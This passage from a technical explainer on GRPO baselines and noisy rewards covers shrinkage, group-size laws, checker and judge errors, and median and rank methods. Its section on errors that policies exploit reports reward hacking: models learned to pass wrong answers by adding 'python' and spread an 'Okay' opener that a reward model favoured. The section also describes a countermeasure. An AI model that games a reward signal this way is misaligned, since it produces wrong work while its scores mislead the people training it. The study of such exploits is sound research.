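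The method's use of history contributes little of this gain. When Yang and colleagues replaced the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the smaller model still averaged between 47.8% and 48.1%. At least 1.3 of the 2.2 points therefore came from reweighting by difficulty alone. The consistent gains make HA-DW worth considering as a way to favour some prompts over others, but they aren't evidence that the group mean was biased.

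### Borrowing from other prompts

A more direct remedy for a noisy baseline is to estimate it better, using the responses to other prompts in the same batch. Their scores give some information about a prompt's likely score, which is especially useful when the group is small. If both responses in a group of two fail but half of all responses in the batch pass, the prompt's true pass rate is probably above zero.

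In the 1950s and early 1960s, the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James showed that separate averages are not the best way to estimate three or more means at once. For normally distributed data, pulling all the averages towards a common value reduces the total squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, apply this idea, known as shrinkage, to the group baseline. They use

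b = (1 − λ) × leave-one-out mean + λ × average over the other prompts

When the batch contains many prompts, the best weight λ is close to v/(v + s), where v is the variance of a leave-one-out mean around its prompt's true mean and s is the variance of the true means across prompts. The baseline relies more on other prompts when groups are small, because v is then large, and more on the prompt's own group when prompts differ widely in difficulty, because s is then large. The formula doesn't assume normally distributed scores.

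Suppose the scores for a single prompt have a variance of 0.15 on average, and the pass rates of different prompts have a variance of 0.1. A leave-one-out mean in a group of two uses one score, so v is 0.15 and λ is 0.6. In a group of four, v is 0.05 and λ is 0.33. In a group of 16, λ is 0.09.

The estimate of λ for a prompt uses only scores from other prompts, so the whole baseline is independent of the response whose gradient it multiplies. The gradient estimate is therefore unbiased, even though the baseline is usually a biased estimate of the prompt's mean score.

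Shrinkage also lets uniform groups affect the policy. With λ at 0.33 and a batch average of 0.5, each response gets −0.17 in a group of four failures and +0.17 in a group of four passes.

Zeng and colleagues compared shrinkage with the leave-one-out mean in several kinds of training. In four experiments, shrinkage reduced the estimated gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1%. The largest reduction is hard to attribute to the baseline alone. If gradient length is unrelated to the score, even the exact mean would reduce the variance by only 1/G compared with the leave-one-out mean, or by half in groups of two. In the example with groups of four, the expected reduction from shrinkage is about 8%. The measurements come from separate training runs, whose policies had probably diverged, and a policy that has become more certain tends to have a less variable gradient. In comparisons on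 saved checkpoints, which avoid this problem, shrinkage still brought the update closer to the true gradient.

They also varied the group size while training a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each training step used 64 questions, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Responses per question | Best of five other baselines | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
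| 2 | 54.82% | 55.22% |
| 4 | 56.47% | 57.33% |
| 8 | 58.31% | 58.93% |

Shrinkage did best at every group size, but always by less than a point. Going from two responses to eight added 3.7 points, but it also quadrupled the total number of responses. Larger models gained more from shrinkage in other tests. With groups of four, their accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms.

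With reward models, the zero point can also differ between prompts, and another prompt's average may then be irrelevant. The formula partly protects against this, since large differences in offset increase s and reduce λ. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, shrinkage raised the win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on Arena-Hard and from 20.2% to 23.4% on a creative writing benchmark.

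### Keeping a baseline from earlier steps

A developer can also use the average score from earlier training steps as the baseline. This average doesn't depend on the current response, so it causes no bias even if it is out of date, but it then adds noise in proportion to its squared error.

Suppose a prompt's pass rate has risen from 30% to 50% since the developer last measured it. The squared error of the stored value is 0.04, whereas the leave-one-out mean of a group of four has a variance of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The stored value is still the better baseline if it averages enough earlier responses to have little noise. It loses this advantage if the developer measured it with only four responses or if the pass rate has changed by much more.

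de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested a stored average outside language modelling. They trained small networks on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah run, with ten runs per setting. One baseline was a moving average of the total rewards from earlier attempts, or episodes. It did no better than the other baselines that work without a value network, including the average of the current batch. Even a random number, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the rewards, gave similar results.

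PPO with its value network did much better than all of them on every task except the pole task, so the accuracy of the average was probably not the main problem. The simpler baselines give every action in an episode the same credit, which a value network avoids. This experiment is weak evidence about stored averages for individual prompts, because each network learned only one task and the average didn't have to account for differences in prompt difficulty.

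### Choosing the group size

Larger groups reduce both sign errors and uniform groups, but with a fixed number of responses per step they leave room for fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, derive the best compromise for the plain update with the leave-one-out mean. With B prompts and G responses to each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

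c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts. The other two constants are the oracle's noise, c₂, and the extra noise from estimating the true mean, c₃. If the total number of responses is N = BG, the error becomes

(1/N) × (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1))

The term with c₁ grows with the group and the term with c₃ shrinks. The sum is smallest at

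G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

An earlier version of the law, by Zhou and colleagues, lacked the 1 because it approximated G(G − 1) as G². The formula averages over all groups, so it already accounts for uniform ones.

Gong and colleagues measured the constants after 150 training steps on five datasets, using only the parameters in the last four layers of each model. The ratio c₃/c₁ ranged from 7 for converting numbers between bases to 507 for DAPO-Math-17k, a set of harder mathematics problems. The best group size is therefore about 4 for base conversion, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for DAPO-Math-17k. The table shows how much larger the gradient error is at each group size than at the best one, calculated from their ratios.

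| Group size | Base conversion | GSM8K | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 73% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| 8 | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| 16 | 74% | 0% | 1% |
| 32 | 188% | 2% | 0% |
| 64 | 420% | 10% | 4% |

For the two mathematics datasets, any group size from 8 to 32 is within 6% of the best, which is consistent with developers often using groups of 16 and 32. Base conversion is different because its gradients vary more between prompts, relative to the noise, so using fewer prompts to make the groups larger does more harm.

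The ratio also changes during training, so Gong and colleagues estimate it again at intervals from a separate sample of responses. This is difficult because c₁ is tiny compared with the noise in its estimate. A simple estimate is too high, which makes the groups too small. Correcting for that can produce a value of zero or less, and the formula then gives the largest allowed group. They therefore add a safety margin, based on the standard error, to the estimated gradient error of each candidate group size, which discourages very large groups when c₁ is uncertain. The method gave a lower average gradient error than both simpler estimates in 27 of 30 settings.

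They then trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO's mathematics problems and tested it on ten benchmarks.

| Group size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40.81% |
| 8 | 43.68% |
| 16 | 44.20% |
| 32 | 41.39% |
| 64 | 44.47% |
| Adaptive | 45.14% |

The adaptive method did best, but it beat groups of 64 by only 0.7 points. Groups of 32 did about three points worse than groups of 16 or 64, which group size can't sensibly explain. Chance differences between runs are evidently larger than the adaptive method's lead. On GSM8K and three synthetic tasks, where Gong and colleagues averaged five runs, the adaptive method was generally the most accurate throughout training. Across their experiments, it increased training time by 7% to 10%.

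Zhou and colleagues had tested fixed sizes with similarly modest results. On GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per step, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 for 1,024 or 2,048 responses per step and 128 for 4,096. They called the best size universal because the formula doesn't depend on the number of responses or training steps. The later measurements weaken that claim because they show that c₃/c₁ changes as the policy learns.

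A smaller gradient error also doesn't guarantee a proportionally better model. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training with groups of two worked nearly as well as training with groups of 16 when each batch had the same number of responses, although the law predicts a much noisier gradient for groups of two on comparable mathematics problems. The law leaves out several parts of ordinary GRPO training, including the division by the standard deviation, the limits on probability ratios and the optimizer's rescaling of updates. It also assumes the same group size for every prompt, though a prompt that the policy almost always solves needs fewer responses than one with mixed results.

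In experiments on control tasks, de Oliveira and colleagues report that smaller groups outperformed larger ones, even when they controlled for how often the policy was updated. Their default group size was eight episodes. Each group combined episodes from parallel copies of a task, which could begin in different states, so the group's average partly reflected which starting states it contained. In language model training, every response in a group answers the same prompt, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

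De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated episodes limits the benefit of larger groups. That explains why a larger group might not help, but it doesn't fully explain why one would do worse, because a larger mixed group still estimates the average over starting states more accurately than a smaller one.

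## What goes wrong with noisy scores

A small group can give a response the wrong weight even when every score is right. Scores from checkers, judges and reward models also contain errors. Larger groups average out some of these errors but not others.

### Four parts of a score

The observed score of response i has four parts:

Sᵢ = Qᵢ + c + eᵢ + hᵢ

Q is the response's true quality, and c is an offset that every response to the prompt shares. The third part, e, is independent random noise with variance σ². The last, h, is a systematic error that depends on a feature of the response, such as its length. Subtracting the group mean gives

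Sᵢ − M = (Qᵢ − Q̄) + (eᵢ − ē) + (hᵢ − h̄)

where a bar marks the group's average. The offset disappears, including the undetermined constant of a reward model.

The noise does not disappear. A response keeps 1 − 1/G of its own noise and picks up 1/G of the noise of each other response, so the variance is

(1 − 1/G)²σ² + (G − 1)σ²/G² = (1 − 1/G)σ²

In a group of eight, subtracting the mean score leaves 7/8 of the variance of independent noise. It shrinks the variance of true quality by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise doesn't improve. Independent noise still does little lasting harm to a plain centred update, because it is unrelated to the response's gradient g. The product of the noise and g averages to zero, so more samples reduce the noise's effect.

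Unlike random noise, a systematic error h is a function of the response, so E[h g] equals the gradient of the average error. Training therefore raises the average error along with the average quality. Using more samples makes the gradient estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

Suppose a judge adds one point per 100 words to the true quality of the four sky answers:

| Response | True quality | Words | Judge's score | Correct weight | Centred score |
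|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 10 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 10 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 | 9 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 7 | −4 | −2 |

The long ocean answer gets half the downward push it should. If all four answers had 200 words, each would get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. The harm from this flaw in the judge therefore depends on how much the answers in a group differ in length.

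### Checkers that make mistakes

A pass-or-fail checker can pass a wrong response (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). Let a be the probability of the first error and b the probability of the second, so b is not a baseline here. A correct response then scores 1 − b on average and a wrong one scores a. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the expected group mean is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. Subtracting it leaves

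- (1 − p)(1 − a − b) for a correct response
- −p(1 − a − b) for a wrong one

An exact checker would give 1 − p and −p, so errors multiply the expected centred signal by 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the factor is 0.7. In a group where half the responses are correct, the expected weights are +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. A higher learning rate makes up for the smaller update but also magnifies the noise. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about twice as many responses, since 1/0.7² is about 2.

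The signal vanishes when a + b = 1 and reverses when a + b > 1. A checker that passes 60% of wrong responses and fails 50% of correct ones has a factor of 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it trains the policy to produce wrong responses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and test it by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with randomly corrupted scores. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that the checker's errors only delay learning when the factor is positive, so the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with an exact checker. That prediction assumes no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With such a penalty, the factor affects final accuracy as well as the speed of learning, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*,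 a survey of 58 studies.

The survey's measured error rates are far from the point of reversal. The last column here is 1 − a − b.

| Source of scores | False positives | False negatives | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on a calibration set | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

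Two checkers with the same factor can still do different amounts of damage. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a factor of 0.3, Rad and colleagues got a result of 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 without noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found false positives more harmful, using milder noise in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with a clean checker, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

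Dividing by the standard deviation may partly explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, a 10% false-positive rate raises the pass rate to 14.5%, which increases the standard deviation. In large groups, the expected signal after the division falls to 56% of its value without noise, compared with 95% for a 10% false-negative rate. If the policy solves the prompt 95% of the time, false positives leave 95% of the signal and false negatives leave 56%, but the policy has little left to learn on that prompt.

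Dividing by the standard deviation may also explain a surprising result in the survey. Plesner and colleagues reversed every score in up to 15% of groups and lost less than two points of validation reward. Reversing only 10% of individual scores lowered the reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although the factor 1 − a − b is higher in that case (0.8 against 0.7). If all the scores in a group are equal, they stay equal when every score flips, but independent flips can make them differ. At a rate of 10%, at least one score flips in 57% of groups of eight. If all eight answers are wrong and one is falsely marked as a pass, that answer gets a weight of +2.65, the same as a single real success would get.

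The effect of noise also depends on the model being trained. Lv and colleagues ran experiments with PPO, which does not use a group mean. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the scores for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

### Errors that a whole group shares

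Real checkers tend to make the same mistake several times in one group, because the responses often contain the same answer written in the same form. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, measured across 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots and almost zero for answers with units. Xin cautions that differences in difficulty between prompts may account for part of the correlation.

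With a correlation of 0.53, eight responses contain as much information about an average as 1.7 independent ones. Xin takes this as a challenge to the idea that averaging over a group protects training from checker errors. For centred scores, though, a shared error is partly an offset. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the noise variance after centring is

(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/G)σ²

or 0.41σ² in this case, compared with 0.875σ² for independent errors. The cost appears elsewhere, as lost signal. If a checker rejects every correct answer that contains a square root, correct and wrong answers all score 0 and the group teaches the policy nothing.

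Xin also rescored the responses with four configurations of rule-based checkers. Between any two configurations, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response whose weight changed sign. The configurations therefore mostly agree with each other, but they could still share the same errors.

One remedy is to estimate the error rate and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to re-check a random sample of the responses that the rule-based checker rejected. The share it overturns gives a running estimate of b. Gupta and Joshi describe the sample as about 10% of rejections. The correction raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker that wrongly rejected certain formats, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. It must come after dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would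 otherwise cancel it.

### Judges that give the wrong sign

A judge's graded scores can put a good response below the group mean by mistake. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens if errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². A response whose true quality differs from its group's average by d gets the correct sign with probability

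Φ(d / (σ√(1 − 1/G)))

They evaluate the formula for a response one standard deviation of true quality from the group's average. The ratio d²/σ² is then the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variance of true quality with that of the judge's errors. For groups of eight:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct sign |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

Most responses are closer to the average than that. For a response half a standard deviation from the average, with a ratio of 1, the sign is correct only 70% of the time. Larger groups don't help with these mistakes, because most of them come from noise in the response's own score. At the same ratio, the 86% in the table falls to 84% as the group grows.

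Zheng and colleagues also measured how inconsistent current judges are. They wrote 60 travel plans, each for two to eight people with different wishes. Three judges scored every plan from 1 to 10, both in five repeats of the original and in 55 versions with different wording or order but the same content. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight travellers, the score variance was 0.42 across repeats and 1.10 across versions. If the true scores in a group of eight responses have a standard deviation of one point, noise with a variance of 1.10 puts a response whose true score is one point from the group mean on the wrong side of the mean about 15% of the time.

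One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave the same text the same score, but changing the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers moved the plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. The sign formula treats such errors as random, but for this judge they are a fixed function of the text, so they belong in h. A policy can learn which order scores higher, and the formula doesn't account for that.

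### Averaging repeated judgements

Averaging M calls to the judge divides its random variance by M but leaves systematic errors unchanged. For Gemini-3-Flash in this experiment, repeated calls on the same text would not help. For the three judges together, the total variance is 1.10, of which 0.42 is random if the two sources of variation are independent and add up. Making four calls per response instead of one would then reduce the total variance by 29%, to about 0.79.

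With a fixed number of judge calls, it is often better to score new responses than to score the same ones repeatedly. Let V be the variance that a response contributes to the gradient estimate through sampling, and W the variance that the judge adds. With G responses and M calls for each, the total variance is about (V + W/M)/G. Using the calls to score GM different responses gives (V + W)/(GM), which is lower when M > 1 because extra responses average out both kinds of noise. Repeated judging makes sense when generating and training on a response takes much more compute than judging it, as with a long agent session.

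Using several different judges can reduce errors that only one of them makes. But Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which the judgments of nine frontier models on the same answers were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Near-ties

Consider two groups of four responses. One scores 7.01, 7.00, 6.99 and 7.00, and the other scores 9, 7, 5 and 7. Both have a mean of 7, and their centred scores are

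- +0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0
- +2, 0, −2 and 0

The two groups have standard deviations of 0.0071 and 1.41. Dividing each score's difference from its group mean by the group's standard deviation gives +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0 in both groups. A difference of a hundredth of a point, which a judge could easily produce by chance, now changes the policy as much as a difference of two points.

A group whose responses all get the same score has no effect on the policy, but a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly equal scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales up even tiny differences, so nearly every group pushes the policy with full strength.

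Suppose half the prompts in a batch have responses that vary in true quality, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other half have responses of equal quality. The judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With plain centring, noise accounts for 0.5% of the sum of squared weights. Dividing by each group's standard deviation raises this to about 50%, because the groups without real differences then count as much as the others.

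Independent noise still averages out, but it makes the gradient less precise. A systematic error is worse because a tiny bias toward longer answers can determine every weight in a group of equally good responses. Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant prevents the inflation only if it is at least comparable in size to the noise, so a value of 0.0001 would make almost no difference here.

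### Outliers

Three ordinary responses score 7, 6 and 5, and a fourth scores 22. The mean is 10, so the centred scores are −3, −4, −5 and +12, and training makes all three ordinary responses less likely. If the fourth response is that much better, this is the right update. If its true quality is 6 and the judge scored it 16 points too high, the correct centred scores are +1, 0, −1 and 0.

Centring alone preserves the gap of 2 between the best and worst ordinary responses, but dividing by the standard deviation, which is now 6.96, shrinks it to 0.29. Without the error, the gap after division would be 2.83. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that as one score moves towards infinity, its weight approaches √(G − 1) and every other weight approaches −1/√(G − 1), so the differences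 among the ordinary responses vanish.

Subtracting the median instead of the mean keeps one extreme score from moving the baseline much, but Li and colleagues show that this isn't enough by itself. If the method then divides by the root-mean-square distance from the median, the outlier inflates the divisor and pushes the scores of the ordinary responses close to zero. If the divisor resists outliers too, the outlier's own weight can grow without limit.

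Their solution also limits each deviation u, replacing it with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

which is close to u for small deviations and never exceeds κ in size. The table compares the methods on the example. The bounded row uses the median and κ = 2 for simplicity.

| Method | 7 | 6 | 5 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −3 | −4 | −5 | +12 |
| Group mean, divided by the standard deviation | −0.43 | −0.57 | −0.72 | +1.72 |
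| Median | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +15.5 |
| Median, divided by the root mean square | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.19 | +1.99 |
| Median, bounded, then divided by the root mean square | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.99 | +1.64 |
| Ranks scaled from 0 to 1, then centred | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

In the bounded version, the gap between ordinary responses is 1.39, about half of the 2.83 it would be without the error, and the outlier still gets the largest weight. Bounding the deviations also limits the credit for a response that truly is exceptional and, unlike subtracting a baseline, changes what the policy maximizes.

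Li and colleagues use the median as the centre, corrected with information from several other quantiles. For normally distributed scores, the plain median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's in large samples, and the correction can bring the excess down to about 5% under ideal conditions. Their full method, which also makes the probability ratios less sensitive to single tokens, improved on GSPO in mathematical reasoning, summarization and labelling of tool calls. Their strongest guarantee requires at least nine scores, more than many training groups contain.

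### The median in practice

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, tested the median in small groups. The method samples one extra response to make the group odd, subtracts the median and divides by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). The middle response gets a weight of zero, so the number of responses that contribute to the gradient stays the same. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K:

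| Responses used | GRPO | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.90% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 84.60% |

The extra response increased training time by about 7% for groups of four and eight.

Part of the gain for groups of two probably comes from the extra response. At a pass rate of 80%, 68% of groups of two are uniform, compared with 52% of groups of three. A comparison with ordinary GRPO in groups of three would separate the effect of the extra response from the effect of the median.

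Kim attributes the poor results of small groups to weights with the wrong sign. As evidence, Kim reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights in groups of eight and found that reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about four points. But noise in the baseline mostly reverses the signs of weights close to zero, whereas random reversals also affect the largest weights, so the experiment probably overstates the damage from baseline noise.

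The method also works poorly with pure pass-or-fail scores. In a group with an odd number of responses, more than half share the median score, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the division makes the weights of the other responses enormous. Kim's illustration includes a score of 0.5, which suggests that the scores in the experiments were finer than pass or fail.

Without the division, a median baseline for pass-or-fail scores is 0 if most responses fail and 1 if most pass, so the policy learns only from successes on hard prompts and only from failures on easy ones. Using another quantile changes where this switch happens. With the 80th percentile as the baseline, the policy switches to learning from failures once more than a fifth of the group passes.

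Replacing the mean with the median also changes how much weight each prompt gets. In a group of three, the expected update with the median is (1 − 2p + 2p²)∇p, where p is the policy's pass rate on the prompt. The factor is 0.82 at a pass rate of 10% and 0.5 at 50%, whereas with the mean it is 2/3 at every pass rate.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Ranks put a firm limit on outliers, since the best response gets the same score whether it leads by 1 point or 15. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use them in two ways. For open-ended tasks, they spread the ranks evenly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. For tasks with a checker, they add a bonus to the checker's score,

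τ tanh(R/r − 1)

where r is the response's rank, R is the lowest rank in the group and τ sets the size of the bonus.

Using ranks instead of scores makes the problem with near-ties worse, because ranks discard the size of every gap. Scores of 7.01, 7.00, 6.99 and 6.98 produce the same ranks as 9, 7, 5 and 3, so small gaps count as much as large ones even if the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

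The bonus lets a group of all correct or all wrong responses affect the policy, which Niu and colleagues consider a major advantage. In their experiments with ordinary scores, fewer than 40% of groups contained both correct and wrong responses late in training. However, if the method also divides by the standard deviation, τ cancels in a uniform group, so even a tiny bonus affects the policy as much as a full set of scores would. Niu and colleagues limit how negative the weight of a correct response can be and how positive the weight of a wrong one can be, which reduces the damage when the ranking is unreliable.

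They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples to rank several responses together instead of scoring each separately. Two models trained with these ranks did better on mathematics and logic than when trained with GRPO or three related methods, and they wrote shorter responses. The responses were shorter because the ranking puts shorter correct answers first, not because ranks replaced scores. On writing tasks, converting the scores of two existing reward models to ranks improved results in most domains. This is a cleaner test of ranks because the same reward models supplied the scores in both cases.

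### Errors that the policy learns to exploit

A low average error rate doesn't protect training if the policy can produce responses that trigger the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic using checkers with planted faults. When a wrong answer could pass by containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a fault tied to the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stayed at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

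Because the group mean M is subtracted from each score, the effect of a fault depends on how reliably responses can exploit it. If an exploit always passes, it scores 1 and gets a weight of 1 − M, which is positive in any mixed group. If it passes half the time, its average weight is 0.5 − M, which is negative when honest responses pass more than half the time. An unreliable fault like this would be more dangerous on prompts that the policy rarely solves.

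Reward models have similar but less absolute faults. When Baldo and colleagues trained on a reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Suppose a feature adds h points to a response's score and a fraction f of the group has it. After centring, the feature contributes h(1 − f) to the scores of responses that have it and −hf to the others. It has no effect when no response has it, so a rare quirk spreads slowly at first and faster as groups become mixed. Once every response has it, the effect is zero again, so the scores do nothing to remove it.

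To counter this, Baldo and colleagues had a large language model read 32 recent responses every five steps and describe patterns the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller judge then checked every response and subtracted 0.5 for each pattern it found. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the outside benchmark score rose from 3.39 to 3.84 for counselling and from 56.0 to 60.8 for creative writing. The method needs an extra judge call for every response and periodic use of the larger model. The penalty must also be applied before a pattern spreads to every response in a group, because a penalty they all share cancels just as the original bonus did.

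Using the group mean instead of a value network doesn't make noisy scores more accurate. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) argue in *BiasGRPO* that the group mean suits subjective tasks because a value network struggles to predict noisy scores. They trained Phi-2, a small model from 2023, to produce less socially biased text, and GRPO did better than PPO and DPO on all their benchmarks. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.067 with GRPO and 0.143 with PPO, but a smaller spread doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Their reward model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with an outside measure of attacks on identity groups, and subtracting the group mean cannot correct the errors that lower this correlation.

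### Scores from people who disagree

Scores can also differ because people want different things, and the group mean then depends on whose scores it includes. Suppose a lenient user gives two responses 9 and 7, and a strict user gives two others 5 and 3. The group mean is 6, so the centred scores are +3, +1, −1 and −3. Training then raises the probability of the lenient user's lower-scored response and reduces that of the strict user's higher-scored one. Subtracting each user's own average instead gives +1, −1, +1 and −1.

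Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, apply this idea to clusters of users with similar tastes. Their method, Personalized GRPO, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of all past scores for each cluster, and gives a response the weight (S − μ)/s. If the current group has mean M and standard deviation s_G, the weight splits into two parts:

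(S − μ)/s = (s_G/s) × (S − M)/s_G + (M − μ)/s

Normalizing a score by its cluster's past mean and standard deviation gives GRPO's weight, rescaled, plus a term that is the same for every response in the group. For example, if a cluster has a past mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a group scoring 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 gets weights of +2, +1, +1 and 0. GRPO would give +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

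Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours the majority because it treats the scores of different users as interchangeable. In their setup, though, the prompt includes the user's profile, so all the responses in a group are for the same user. Subtracting the group mean therefore already removes the difference between lenient and strict users. The problem in the example arises only when a group mixes users or the baseline is an average over the whole batch.

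In an experiment on MovieLens, a collection of film preferences, Qwen3-8B had to choose which of four films a user watched next. Personalized GRPO reached 65.77% and GRPO 63.79%. The gain may have little to do with clusters, because the method also makes two other changes. It lets groups whose scores are all the same affect the policy, and it replaces each group's standard deviation with a stable one, which avoids inflating tiny differences in score. However, ten clusters did better than one in the training curves, which is more direct evidence that separate baselines help.

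When a single response has to serve everyone, such as one travel plan for eight people, no baseline can settle a disagreement about it. The score has to reflect a choice about how much each person counts. Zheng and colleagues found that a judge's implicit weights shift when the wording of a plan changes. They instead score the plan separately for each traveller and combine the results using weights fixed in advance, giving more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet.

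They used these scores to train Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO. On 650 new planning tasks, the model scored 7.07 for benefit to the group, compared with 6.50 after training on a single overall score and 6.17 before GRPO. Its fairness score was 49.82, compared with 46.42 and 48.11. Shifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in the judge's scores, so the fixed weights probably contributed less to the improvement than the separate checks for each traveller, some of which use tools instead of a judge's opinion.
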